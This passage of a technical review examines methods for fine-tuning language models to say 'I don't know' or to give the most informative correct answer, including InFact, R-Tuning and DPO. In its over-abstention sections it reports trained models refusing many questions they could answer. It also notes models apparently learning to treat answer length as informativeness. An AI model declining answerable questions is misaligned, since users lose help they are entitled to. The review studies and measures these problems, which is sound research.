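When the answer key lacks an alias, the grader rejects correct answers that use it. QAMPARI accepts any alias listed in Wikidata. GRANOLA's looser grader accepts an answer that shares enough words with a correct one, so "London" can match "London Borough of Sutton" and earn credit for detail it doesn't give.

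Answer keys often lack whole items too. Amouyal and colleagues spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 QAMPARI test questions looking for more correct answers. They found some for 70% of the questions, with an average of about three across all 200. In a test, these gaps lower precision a little without changing which model comes out ahead. They are more serious in InFact's training, where a reply counts as false if it includes even one correct item that is missing from the key. A model that can name such items could learn to name fewer items or abstain.

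Other answers go out of date. QAMPARI uses a copy of Wikipedia from August 1, 2021, and the Brooklyn Nets have drafted more players since. Adding "as of August 2021" to the question would keep the old answer correct.

### Length, expertise and cost

In list questions, a higher-level answer is almost always longer, so a model can learn to write longer answers without making them more informative. Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 factual mistakes by their trained models and found that in 13% the answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the models had learned to treat length as informativeness. *Granuscore (2026)*, which proposes a measure of detail that needs no reference answers, also treats sentence length as a strong baseline for predicting specificity. Training data can weaken the link between length and level by including questions where the finer answer is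 shorter. GRANOLA already has some, such as one where "Elmer Rice" ranks above "an American playwright".

Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, make many hierarchies easy to build. A program can follow "located in" links upward from a hospital to a country, or collect every item linked to the same award. Some specialist fields already have defined levels. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning (2026)* uses biological ranks but leaves out kingdom and phylum because they are the same for every organism in its data.

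Other fields have no such ladder, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the data could be hard to obtain there. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification (2026)* avoids building one by having a language model judge whether each prediction is less specific, equally specific or more specific than a single detailed label. This saves work on the data, but any mistakes the model makes in judging carry over into the reward.

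Checking answers by hand is expensive even for general-knowledge questions. Amouyal and colleagues paid 24 workers an average of $12.50 an hour to check 30,259 answers, nearly all of them for the development and test questions. Spending 12 minutes on missing answers for each of InFact's 3,000 questions would take 600 hours, and doctors or lawyers would have to do the work if the questions were medical or legal.

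## Finding out what the model knows and fine-tuning it to say "I don't know" to the rest

Before using "I don't know" as a target reply, a developer must find the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer reliably from memory and those it can't. An answer key doesn't show whether a particular model can produce a correct answer, so developers usually quiz the model on the training questions.

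### From sampled answers to training labels

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model answer each training question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Grade every answer against the key.
3. Label the question "known" if the share of correct answers reaches a chosen cut-off, and "unknown" if it doesn't.
4. Use a correct answer as the target reply for each known question, and "I don't know" for each unknown one.
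5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with ordinary SFT.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, give an example of a question whose answer the model doesn't know. They asked one of Meta's open Llama 2 chat models which conductor was married to one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. Its sampled answers included Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis, but the right answer is Daniel Barenboim. After fine-tuning, the model apologized and said it couldn't answer.

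The cut-off determines how many questions get "I don't know" as their target. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions ten times, and gets 10, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0 answers right. The table shows what would happen if the trained model followed its labels perfectly and answered the known questions as accurately as before. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points.

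| Cut-off | Questions labeled unknown | Expected correct answers | Expected wrong answers | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The best cut-off is the break-even confidence, L/(1 + L). That is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.75 when L = 3, which gives the same labels here as 0.8. So a developer who picks a cut-off is also picking an error penalty, perhaps without noticing. Published cut-offs vary widely. Yang and colleagues used 0.1, which implies an L of about 0.11. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) required all ten answers to be right, which taken literally implies an unlimited penalty. At that cut-off, the smallest Llama 2 chat model counted as not knowing the answers to 55% of the paper's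 test questions from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 75% of those from Natural Questions (real Google searches).

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers a question correctly. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly, it will get all ten answers right only 35% of the time, so a cut-off of 1.0 will usually label the question unknown. Grading mistakes have a similar effect, because at that cut-off one wrongly rejected answer is enough to label a known question unknown. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a test that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. The reference answer can also be doubtful. TriviaQA's reference answers include the claim that Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, for which Yang and colleagues found no conclusive evidence. If a model sensibly answers "no" ten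 times, the question will still be labeled unknown.

### Other ways to probe

Testing what the model knows takes the least compute when it answers each question only once. InFact's supervised stage does this with a greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. This takes a tenth of the compute of ten samples, but it doesn't show how likely the model was to answer differently. If a model gives the right birthday 30% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong dates, its greedy answer will probably be right and the question will count as known.

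At the other extreme, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question to build their fine-tuning baselines for TruthRL, and labeled a question unknown only if all 256 were wrong. This rule is so lenient that a question the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as known.

Both of these probes need an answer key. Agreement between samples doesn't. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, tested a version that asks each question ten times and computes the entropy of the answers:

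u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the samples that gave answer a. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, a split of six, three and one has an entropy of 0.90, and ten different answers have an entropy of 2.30. They labeled the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain, so the proportion labeled uncertain is always 50%, however much the model knows.

They compared labels based on agreement with labels from an answer key, using average precision, a score that is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Agreement scored higher in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of simple facts, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Agreement also can't detect a consistent mistake, because if a model repeats the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy of its answers is 0.

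A model can also check its own answers. In a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), the model answers a question and then labels its answer true or false. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with TriviaQA questions rephrased as sentences to complete. Withholding every answer that the model didn't label true raised precision from 52.0% to 58.8% but lowered recall from 52.0% to 47.5%. They got much better results by grouping sampled answers by meaning and keeping an answer only if more than half the samples fell into one group, which raised precision to 68.5% and recall to 52.5%.

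Asking the model for a confidence score instead of a verdict has a similar problem. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models from several families consistently gave high confidence scores to wrong answers when a prompt asked for both an answer and a score. Their scores were close to zero when they declined to answer, but a developer can find those questions without a probe. This probe would miss the wrong answers given with high confidence, which are the ones that need relabeling.

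### Why the target reply matters

Finding the questions a model can't answer is useful because how a developer handles them in training affects how the model handles unfamiliar questions later. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that as questions become less familiar, a fine-tuned model drifts toward a default reply, and that this default depends on the target answers given for unfamiliar examples in training.

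Birthdays show why this might happen. Suppose the training data include the birthdays of a thousand people the model has never heard of. It can't work out the dates from what it knows, so unless it memorizes each one, the best it can do is learn to give a plausible date when asked about someone unfamiliar. If the target answers are all "I don't know" instead, the easiest pattern to learn is to abstain when the name is unfamiliar.

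Fine-tuning is also a poor way to teach new facts. In controlled experiments with short factual questions, models learned examples containing new facts much more slowly than examples that fit what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe the same tradeoff in general instruction data, where unfamiliar material makes a model's replies more informative but less accurate on new tasks.

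Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 8,000 TriviaQA questions. They trained one to answer "I don't know" to questions it didn't know, and the other to give the reference answer to every question. About a quarter of those reference answers were ones the model was very unlikely to know. They then tested both models on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly. The model trained to abstain got 95.9% right, and the model trained on reference answers got 87.7%.

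Their main experiment compared different training targets for the same questions. The simplest version uses one target per question, either a correct answer or "I don't know". A second version adds a phrase to each correct answer that reflects how many of the ten samples were right, from "I'm absolutely certain that" down to "I'm really not sure about this, but". A third puts all ten samples into the training set and replaces each wrong one with "I don't know", so a question the model got right nine times appears nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know".

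The table gives results for the Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. The second column covers TriviaQA questions that neither the original nor the trained model answered correctly, and the third covers those that the original answered correctly. The last column covers questions that each asked who wrote a particular scientific paper from 2023, chosen so that the model couldn't know the answers.

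| Method | Declined, of those neither got right | Declined, of those the original got right | TriviaQA accuracy | Declined, 2023 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 28.9% |
| One target per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% | 34.2% |
| Confidence phrases | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% | 79.9% |
| All ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% | 86.2% |

The confidence phrases helped most on the questions about papers, where the simplest version still invented authors about two-thirds of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that finer labels let the model learn the boundary of its knowledge more precisely. That seems plausible for the confidence phrases, which used the same cut-off of 0.1 as the simplest version and hardly increased the number of good answers the model withheld.

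The comparison is less clear for the third version. If a model got a question right three times in ten, the training set contains seven abstentions and three answers for that question, so the trained model will most likely abstain. The effective cut-off is therefore closer to 0.5 than to 0.1, which would make the model decline more even if it had learned nothing extra about what it knows.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues use a different training target in their method, R-Tuning. They ask the model each question once and check its reply against the answer key. The target is always the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" if the original reply was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, although it marks them as doubtful. After training, the model answers first and then completes the words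 "I am", so a developer can rank answers by confidence or withhold the unsure ones.

R-Tuning raised the average precision of LLaMA 13B, the largest model tested, from 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning to 68.9 on MMLU subjects seen in training. On ParaRel it rose only from 94.0 to 94.4, and the 7B model did worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning on kinds of facts it hadn't trained on (74.6 against 78.1). The effect was much larger on questions with no answer, such as those about invented concepts. R-Tuned models refused between 87% and 99% of these, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. But a question about something that doesn't exist is easier to recognize than an ordinary question whose answer the model doesn't know.

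### Learning to abstain from ordinary text

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the InFact paper, found a way to do without questions and labels altogether. They added a new token, a unit of text like a word, to the model's vocabulary to stand for "I don't know". They then continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's most likely next token is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to the new one. The share that moves is

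λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

For example, suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then λ is 0.25, and the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% "I don't know". If "France" had only 0.03, λ would be about 0.48. The factor of ½ keeps the new token's share of the target from exceeding the correct token's. When the model's first choice is right, λ is zero and an extra term, −log(1 − p(IDK)), discourages the model from using the new token.

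After a billion tokens of this training, Mistral 7B's precision on TriviaQA rose from 52.0% to 72.5% while its recall stayed at 52.0%, so on balance it lost almost no correct answers. On PopQA, which turns database facts into questions, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1% but recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Checking agreement between samples, without any training, gave almost the same recall as the trained model on each set, with precision of 68.5% on TriviaQA and 68.7% on PopQA. This check therefore achieves much of what the new token does without training, but it requires sampling several answers for every question.

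The method failed on the smallest models, those with 70 or 160 million parameters. Their recall collapsed, probably because they predict so many tokens wrongly that the new token becomes a target almost everywhere in training. A model can also fail to predict the next word either because it doesn't know a fact or because several words would have done equally well. The formula treats both as ignorance, though the good results on factual questions suggest that the model learns to separate them to some extent.

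### Probing in a developer's own training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes how Meta tested which facts Llama 3 had retained from pretraining. Meta took passages from the pretraining text, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled several answers from the model. Llama 3 then graded the answers on how informative they were and whether they agreed with the passage, which served as the answer key. If the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training target.

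*ConfQA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) later used a simpler method, training a model to keep its answer if it was correct and to say "I am unsure" if it wasn't. The training data is limited to single, simple facts, and a prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The paper reports that hallucination fell from 20–40% to under 5% on several benchmarks. This reduction is impressive, but it needs to be considered together with the number of correct answers.

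When the model says it is unsure, Huang and colleagues' system searches for documents and tries again. If a search usually finds the answer, abstaining causes a short delay instead of leaving the question unanswered, so an abstention deserves a score well above zero and the break-even confidence rises. A model that abstains too often would be irritating on its own but may be quite acceptable with search.

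### Declining too much

Without a search to fall back on, over-abstention is the most serious weakness of this kind of fine-tuning. After SFT on their ten-sample labels, the model that Cheng and colleagues trained gave these results on TriviaQA:

- 28.6% of questions answered correctly
- 6.0% answered wrongly
- 46.2% declined and labeled unknown
- 19.2% declined although labeled known

Only 45% of the questions were labeled known, so the model declined about 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Its precision was 83%, but it answered barely a third of the questions.

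Over-abstention also appears with very lenient labels, so a strict cut-off can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues trained a baseline to answer "I don't know" to unknown questions, meaning those the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts. They call it R-Tuning, although R-Tuning originally kept the answer and added "I am unsure" after it. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had no access to documents, this training cut its average error rate across four benchmarks from 61.4% to 11.3%, but also cut its accuracy from 22.7% to 9.8%.

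The model went from answering 84% of the questions to answering 21%, and its precision rose from 27% to 46%. Withholding answers at random to reach the same coverage would have left 5.7% of the questions answered correctly and 15.4% wrongly, with precision still at 27%, so the training taught the model something about which questions to decline. It avoided nearly four errors for each correct answer it lost, which is worthwhile if an error is at least a third as bad as a correct answer is good. TruthRL's reinforcement learning had a better trade-off, with 18.6% of the questions answered correctly and 12.9% wrongly.

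The form of the training target made a large difference in the same tests. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen on its own written reasoning, choosing an attempt that ended in "I don't know" for each unknown question and one that ended in the right answer for each known question. They labeled questions by the same rule, but this model answered 72% of the questions, getting 23.8% of the total right and 48.4% wrong. The cut-off therefore determines how many abstentions the training data contain, but not how many the trained model produces.

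One likely cause of the excess abstention is that "I don't know" is always the same sentence, while answers differ. Suppose a model gives a question a 0.5 probability of being one it knows. "I don't know" then gets a probability of 0.5, and the other 0.5 is divided among several possible answers, the most likely of which may get only 0.3. A model that always picks its most likely reply will abstain, even if that answer would have been right 60% of the time had the model answered.

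Over-abstention can also appear suddenly when a few questions in a new format are added to the training set. The all-samples version of the model that Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA rarely declined MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It declined 9.5% of those that neither it nor the original model got right. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 in its training set raised this to 79.0%. But the model then also declined 44.6% of the questions that the original had answered correctly, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%.

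Preference tuning can undo some of the damage. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of their data and then used DPO on the other half. The DPO pairs ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for questions the model knew, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions it didn't. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3%, while correct abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. On Natural Questions, which the model hadn't been trained on, correct answers rose by less than correct abstentions fell.

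To avoid committing to one cut-off, they also combined the labels from all ten into a single training set and put a confidence level in each prompt, so that a user could adjust how cautiously the same model answered. At the strictest setting, it answered 27.4% of questions correctly and rightly declined 48.6%, about the same as the model trained for that cut-off alone.

### Labels that fit only one model

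A label of "unknown" describes one model at one point in its training. Cheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Llama 2 on labels taken from two other models of similar size. Its correct answers fell from 28.6% to 18.4% with labels from Mistral, and to 8.9% with labels from Baichuan.

The borrowed sets contained many more "I don't know" targets, which is a simpler explanation for part of that drop. But the model's precision barely changed. It was 83% with its own labels, 85% with Mistral's and 84% with Baichuan's, while coverage fell from 35% to 22% to 11%. A model that is good at choosing which questions to answer should become noticeably more precise when it gives only a third as many answers. This one apparently withheld correct and incorrect answers in similar proportions.

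A model's own labels can also go out of date, because further training changes what it can answer. Wei and colleagues tried adding their 256-sample labels to TruthRL's three-valued reward, so that the model earned a point for abstaining on questions labeled unknown. The average score, correct answers minus wrong ones, fell slightly from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while what the model knew changed. They didn't test that explanation by probing again during training, and the difference is small.

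Probing again would take a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 87,622 questions, or about 876,000 answers for one model. At 256 answers per question, the same set would need more than 22 million. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who compared abstention methods at matched coverage, consider this computation and the dependence on one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the main drawbacks of the approach. Reinforcement learning avoids both because it grades the model's current answers during training.

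Labeling each question either known or unknown also discards partial knowledge. A probe that checked the three birthdays ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils against the full date would label the question unknown. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to say "I don't know" when it could have said "1958".

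## Tuning a model toward the most informative answer it gets right

Cohen and colleagues designed InFact, a training method built around answer hierarchies, to keep partial answers such as "1958" instead of replacing them with "I don't know". In the first stage, structure tuning, they fine-tune the model on targets that depend on how good its own answer was. In the second, alignment, they use DPO or PPO to favor replies that score higher under the level-based reward, which shrinks as answers get vaguer and is −1 for an error.

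### Structure tuning

Structure tuning chooses the target for each training question based on the model's own answer. If the answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know". If it is correct, the target is an answer from the next more informative level, unless the model's answer is already at the top level, in which case the question is removed from the training set. The table shows how this works for the question of where Barack Obama was born.

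| The model's answer | Fine-tuning target |
|---|---|
| "The United States" (level 3) | "Honolulu" |
| "Honolulu" (level 2) | The name of the hospital |
| The name of the hospital (level 1) | None |
| "Chicago" | "I don't know" |

Moving up one level at a time makes sense, because a model that names the right country is more likely to know the city than the hospital. But the procedure doesn't check that the model knows the more informative answer. If the model never learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, the target is a new fact, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts tends to make models hallucinate. A developer could reduce this risk by sampling several answers from the model and using the most informative correct one as the target, though this takes more computation.

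Skipping the top-level answers also leaves the training set with a high proportion of abstentions. Suppose a model gives a top-level answer to 46 of 100 questions, a vaguer correct answer to 10 and a wrong answer to 44. The training set then contains 44 abstentions and only 10 answers. Qwen2.5-7B's scores on GRANOLA imply roughly these proportions if λ, which sets the discount for vagueness, is 0.5. Despite the imbalance, Llama 3.1 8B answered 87% of TriviaQA's questions after this stage alone.

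Each stage runs for 256 steps with 256 examples per step, or 65,536 examples in total. With 3,000 questions and one target each, every structure-tuning target would appear more than 20 times, which is probably enough for the model to memorize many of them.

### What DPO does with the reward

In the alignment stage, the five possible replies about Obama's birthplace have rewards of 1 for the hospital, 0.71 for Honolulu, 0.58 for the United States, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for Chicago. They form ten pairs. These are the four pairs of neighbors:

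| Preferred reply | Other reply | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Honolulu | 0.29 |
| Honolulu | The United States | 0.13 |
| The United States | "I don't know" | 0.58 |
| "I don't know" | Chicago | 1.00 |

PPO uses the rewards themselves. It compares each sampled reply's reward with an estimate of the model's usual reward, so the reply "Chicago" changes the model much more than "the United States" does. DPO uses only the first two columns of the table.

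The reason lies in how DPO's inventors derived it. They started from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. The ideal model for that objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

p_start(reply) × exp(reward/β)

where p_start is the reply's probability before training. Solving for the reward gives β log(p/p_start) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the question. DPO treats the first part as the reply's estimated reward, r̂. It also assumes that the preferred reply wins a comparison with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant cancels out in the difference, which leaves

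loss = −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(other))

The numbers 0.71 and 0.58 don't appear in this formula. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that DPO takes account of which reply is better but not by how much. Changing the discount from 1/√j to 1/j, or the error penalty from 1 to 100, would produce the same pairs. So the break-even confidences that follow from InFact's reward apply to the PPO version but not directly to the DPO version. Cohen and colleagues trained every model with DPO and only the smallest with PPO as well.

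With DPO, developers can choose the mix of preference pairs to set the error penalty, which determines when the model should abstain. Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability q on a group of questions that look alike to it. If each question contributes one pair, a share q of the pairs ranks the answer above "I don't know" and the rest rank it below. Training then makes answering more likely relative to abstaining when q is above 0.5 and less likely when q is below 0.5, as an error penalty of 1 would. If the developer includes each pair with a wrong answer L times, the threshold becomes L/(1 + L), the usual break-even confidence for a penalty of L.

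Because DPO ignores the reward sizes, it also changes when a model should choose a specific answer over a vague one. Under InFact's reward, an ideal model that is 95% sure of the country should name the city only if it is at least about 88% sure of it. Suppose the model's city is right for 80% of similar questions and only the country is right for the other 20%. Then 80% of the DPO pairs that compare the two answers favor the city, and training pushes the model toward naming it. DPO can therefore make a model more specific than the reward would justify. Some readers would prefer the more specific answers, but in this example the city would be wrong one time in five.

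Amini and colleagues restore some of the lost information by subtracting an offset from the difference in estimated rewards. The offset grows with the real difference in quality, so the model has to separate "I don't know" from "Chicago" by more than it separates "Honolulu" from "the United States". When they trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to write positive movie reviews, the version with the offset produced 66% to 100% of the best tradeoffs between reward and drift from the starting model. They didn't test it on factual questions.

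For abstention, an offset has less effect than repeating pairs. Suppose the penalty L is 3 and each offset equals the difference in reward, which is 1 for a correct answer over an abstention and 3 for an abstention over an error. The offsets then move the tipping point from 0.5 to only about 0.57, while repeating the pairs would move it to 0.75. This is because each pair can influence training only up to a limit, however large its offset.

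### Fewer errors, and fewer correct answers

Cohen and colleagues trained five small open models: Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the models on TriviaQA, PopQA, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. The original models never abstained, so their precision and recall were equal.

For Llama 3.1 8B, precision on TriviaQA rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, while recall fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. On Natural Questions, precision rose from 28.9% to 61.7% and recall fell from 28.9% to 21.5%. Coverage is recall divided by precision, and the remaining figures are calculated from it. The net score in the last column is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

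| Benchmark | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Coverage after | Net score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% → 47.2% | 46.5% → 20.1% | 67.3% | 7.0 → 27.1 |
| PopQA | 38.5% → 35.9% | 61.5% → 18.9% | 54.8% | −23.0 → 17.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9% → 26.2% | 65.1% → 17.9% | 44.1% | −30.2 → 8.3 |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% → 21.5% | 71.1% → 13.3% | 34.8% | −42.2 → 8.2 |
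| PIQA | 80.2% → 75.1% | 19.8% → 11.3% | 86.4% | 60.4 → 63.8 |

The trained model made far fewer errors, and it abstained selectively. If it had abstained at random at the same coverage, it would have answered only 10.1% of Natural Questions correctly, less than half its actual rate. On that dataset, it avoided about eight errors for each correct answer it lost, compared with about four on TriviaQA and fewer than two on PIQA, where the original model was usually right.

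The paper also says that recall "tends to not show any major drop". Recall fell in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, but in 17 of them the model lost less than a tenth of its correct answers, so the claim is fair for most of the results. The claim fits best for Qwen, which lost about 3% on TriviaQA and 5% on Natural Questions. But Llama 3.1 8B lost a quarter of its correct answers on both TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, and Mistral lost over a fifth on Natural Questions. A developer who cares about errors would probably still accept those losses, although the model would look worse if measured only by accuracy.

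Cohen and colleagues compared InFact with several ways of making a model abstain without retraining it. Some withhold answers that seem doubtful based on the model's probabilities, its own true-or-false judgment or the agreement between samples. The simplest prompt the model to abstain when unsure, with or without worked examples.

The prompt with examples did surprisingly well. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the net score to 21.6 on TriviaQA and 4.4 on Natural Questions, compared with InFact's 27.1 and 8.2. Across the four factual benchmarks, it achieved between about three-quarters and nine-tenths of InFact's improvement in net score. But on Natural Questions, where the two methods gave almost the same number of correct answers, the prompted model got 17.0% of the questions wrong, compared with 13.3% for the InFact model. On PIQA, the prompted model declined to answer so often that its net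 score fell below the original model's.

The paper says InFact has the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for every model and benchmark, which is a slight overstatement. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the prompt with examples had an F1 of 37.2, compared with 36.4 for InFact. For Qwen on PIQA, the untrained model had an F1 of 78.6, compared with 76.4 for InFact.

### Whether the answers became more informative

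InFact raised Llama 3.1 8B's informativeness score on GRANOLA from 53.4 to 64.2. Plain fine-tuning, without InFact's two stages, raised the score to 58.0, so it accounts for over 40% of the gain.

Even the rest of the gain may not come from more specific answers. Before training, Qwen correctly answered 55.5% of GRANOLA's questions at some level of specificity and had an informativeness score of 51.7. Each correct answer earns at most one point, so making those answers more specific could alone have raised the score only to 55.5, but it reached 60.7. Assuming that abstentions earn nothing, as in GRANOLA's own scoring, at least 5.2 of the 9.0 points must come from questions that Qwen had previously gotten wrong.

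This is a little odd, because Qwen answered slightly fewer TriviaQA questions correctly than before. One likely reason is that Cohen and colleagues used GRANOLA for both training and evaluation. Its questions come from a limited set of templates, so a model trained on a thousand of these questions should have learned what kind of answer each template calls for. A fairer test of informativeness would use questions from another source.

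Qwen's scores also show little of the problem that InFact is meant to solve, since most of the model's correct answers were already at or near the most specific level.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) looks at this more directly by comparing the probabilities models assign to two completions of a statement, one correct but generic and the other specific but wrong. Smaller models assigned higher probability to the generic completions, and larger models to the specific ones. One explanation it offers is that much of the training text comes from encyclopedias and news articles, which are usually specific. If this pattern holds generally, teaching large models when to be vaguer matters more than pushing them toward detail. InFact's results only cover models up to 8B parameters.

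Image models may be different. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* found that multimodal models tended to give generic labels when asked what a picture showed. A developer should therefore measure how often a model's correct answers are too vague before training it to be more specific.

The results on lists are harder to explain by the reward. On QAMPARI, Qwen named 11.5% of the correct items, up from 5.2%, while its precision barely changed, from 22.4% to 22.8%, so it must also have named roughly twice as many false items. InFact's reward is −1 for any list that includes a false item, so a model that followed it would have given short lists or abstained. Qwen seems to have learned that longer lists are better without learning how heavily the reward penalizes false items.

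On RoMQA, the same share rose from 4.9% to 10.9% for Qwen, but plain fine-tuning raised it to 9.9%, so InFact's stages added much less than on QAMPARI.

### How much each stage contributes

Cohen and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two stages. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with coverage and net score calculated from precision and recall.

| Training | GRANOLA informativeness | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA net score |
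|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.5% | 53.5% | 100% | 7.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 58.0 | 54.7% | 54.7% | 100% | 9.4 |
| Structure tuning only | 57.4 | 57.1% | 49.9% | 87.4% | 12.4 |
| Alignment only | 61.1 | 59.5% | 49.1% | 82.5% | 15.7 |
| Both | 64.2 | 70.1% | 47.2% | 67.3% | 27.1 |

Structure tuning on its own made answers no more informative than plain fine-tuning did, although its targets are always one level above the model's correct answers. Alignment did more for both informativeness and precision.

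The two stages together improved the net score by 20.1 points, more than the 5.4 and 8.7 points they achieved separately. Compared with alignment alone, using both stages made the model decline another 15.2% of the questions and lowered its recall by 1.9 points. So only about one in eight of the additional abstentions seems to have replaced a correct answer.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the untrained models couldn't abstain effectively, and that structure tuning enabled them to. DPO's formula makes this plausible, because it rewards changes relative to the starting model. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% chance of replying "I don't know" and a 30% chance of replying "Chicago". If training raises the first to 1% and lowers the second to 3%, the odds of "I don't know" against "Chicago" improve a hundredfold, and the loss for that pair falls. But "Chicago" is still three times as likely.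 A model that has already learned to say "I don't know" during structure tuning needs a much smaller change to make abstaining the more likely reply.

### DPO against PPO

The only direct comparison of the two algorithms for this task is on Llama 3.2 1B.

| Benchmark | DPO precision | DPO recall | PPO precision | PPO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.8% | 40.6% | 61.5% | 43.0% |
| PopQA | 47.6% | 31.0% | 47.2% | 31.5% |
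| TruthfulQA | 49.8% | 24.5% | 50.1% | 24.8% |
| Natural Questions | 35.9% | 20.0% | 34.1% | 20.4% |
| PIQA | 78.1% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 71.2% |

PPO answered slightly more questions correctly on all five benchmarks, but DPO was more precise on four of them. PPO had the higher F1 on three benchmarks, while DPO had the higher net score on four. Cohen and colleagues judged the gap not statistically significant and used only DPO for the larger models to save computation.

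The differences between PPO and DPO were smaller than one might expect, given that only PPO uses the sizes of the rewards. But neither model showed the behavior the reward is meant to produce. The break-even confidence is 0.5 for a top-level answer and higher for vaguer ones, so a model that followed the rule with accurate confidence would be right at least half the time. On Natural Questions, both 1B models were right only about a third of the time, and both would have scored better by declining every question. Poor estimates of confidence may have mattered more here than the choice of algorithm. The algorithms may also differ more on larger models, which are better at judging what they know.

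### The mistakes that remain

Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 factual mistakes that the trained models still made, 40 from each benchmark, and compared them with the original models' answers.

- In 84% of the cases, the original model was wrong as well.
- In 3%, the trained model had abstained, but the automatic grader didn't recognize this.
- In the remaining 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original one.

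They attribute the first group to missing knowledge, which may explain why the models couldn't answer correctly but not why they didn't abstain. Structure tuning and alignment both train a model to abstain on such questions, so most of the remaining errors are cases where the model failed to do so.

The third group is more worrying because the original answers to these questions were presumably right. If so, training replaced a correct answer with a false one in about one mistake in eight. For example, a model that used to answer "Honolulu" might now name the wrong hospital in Honolulu. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to prefer longer answers, but word counts can't distinguish that from giving more specific answers than its knowledge supports. Checking which part of each long answer is false would help. A false detail added to a correct city suggests that the model was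 too specific, while a false aside about something else suggests padding.

### Errors in the published tables

Some of InFact's published figures can't be right. The row for the 1B model without alignment lists the full model's TruthfulQA figures under PopQA and the full model's Natural Questions figures under TruthfulQA. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the row useless for judging what alignment adds at that size. For Llama 3.1 8B, InFact's RoMQA figures equal those of plain fine-tuning. This could also be a copying error, but if it isn't, InFact added nothing on that benchmark.

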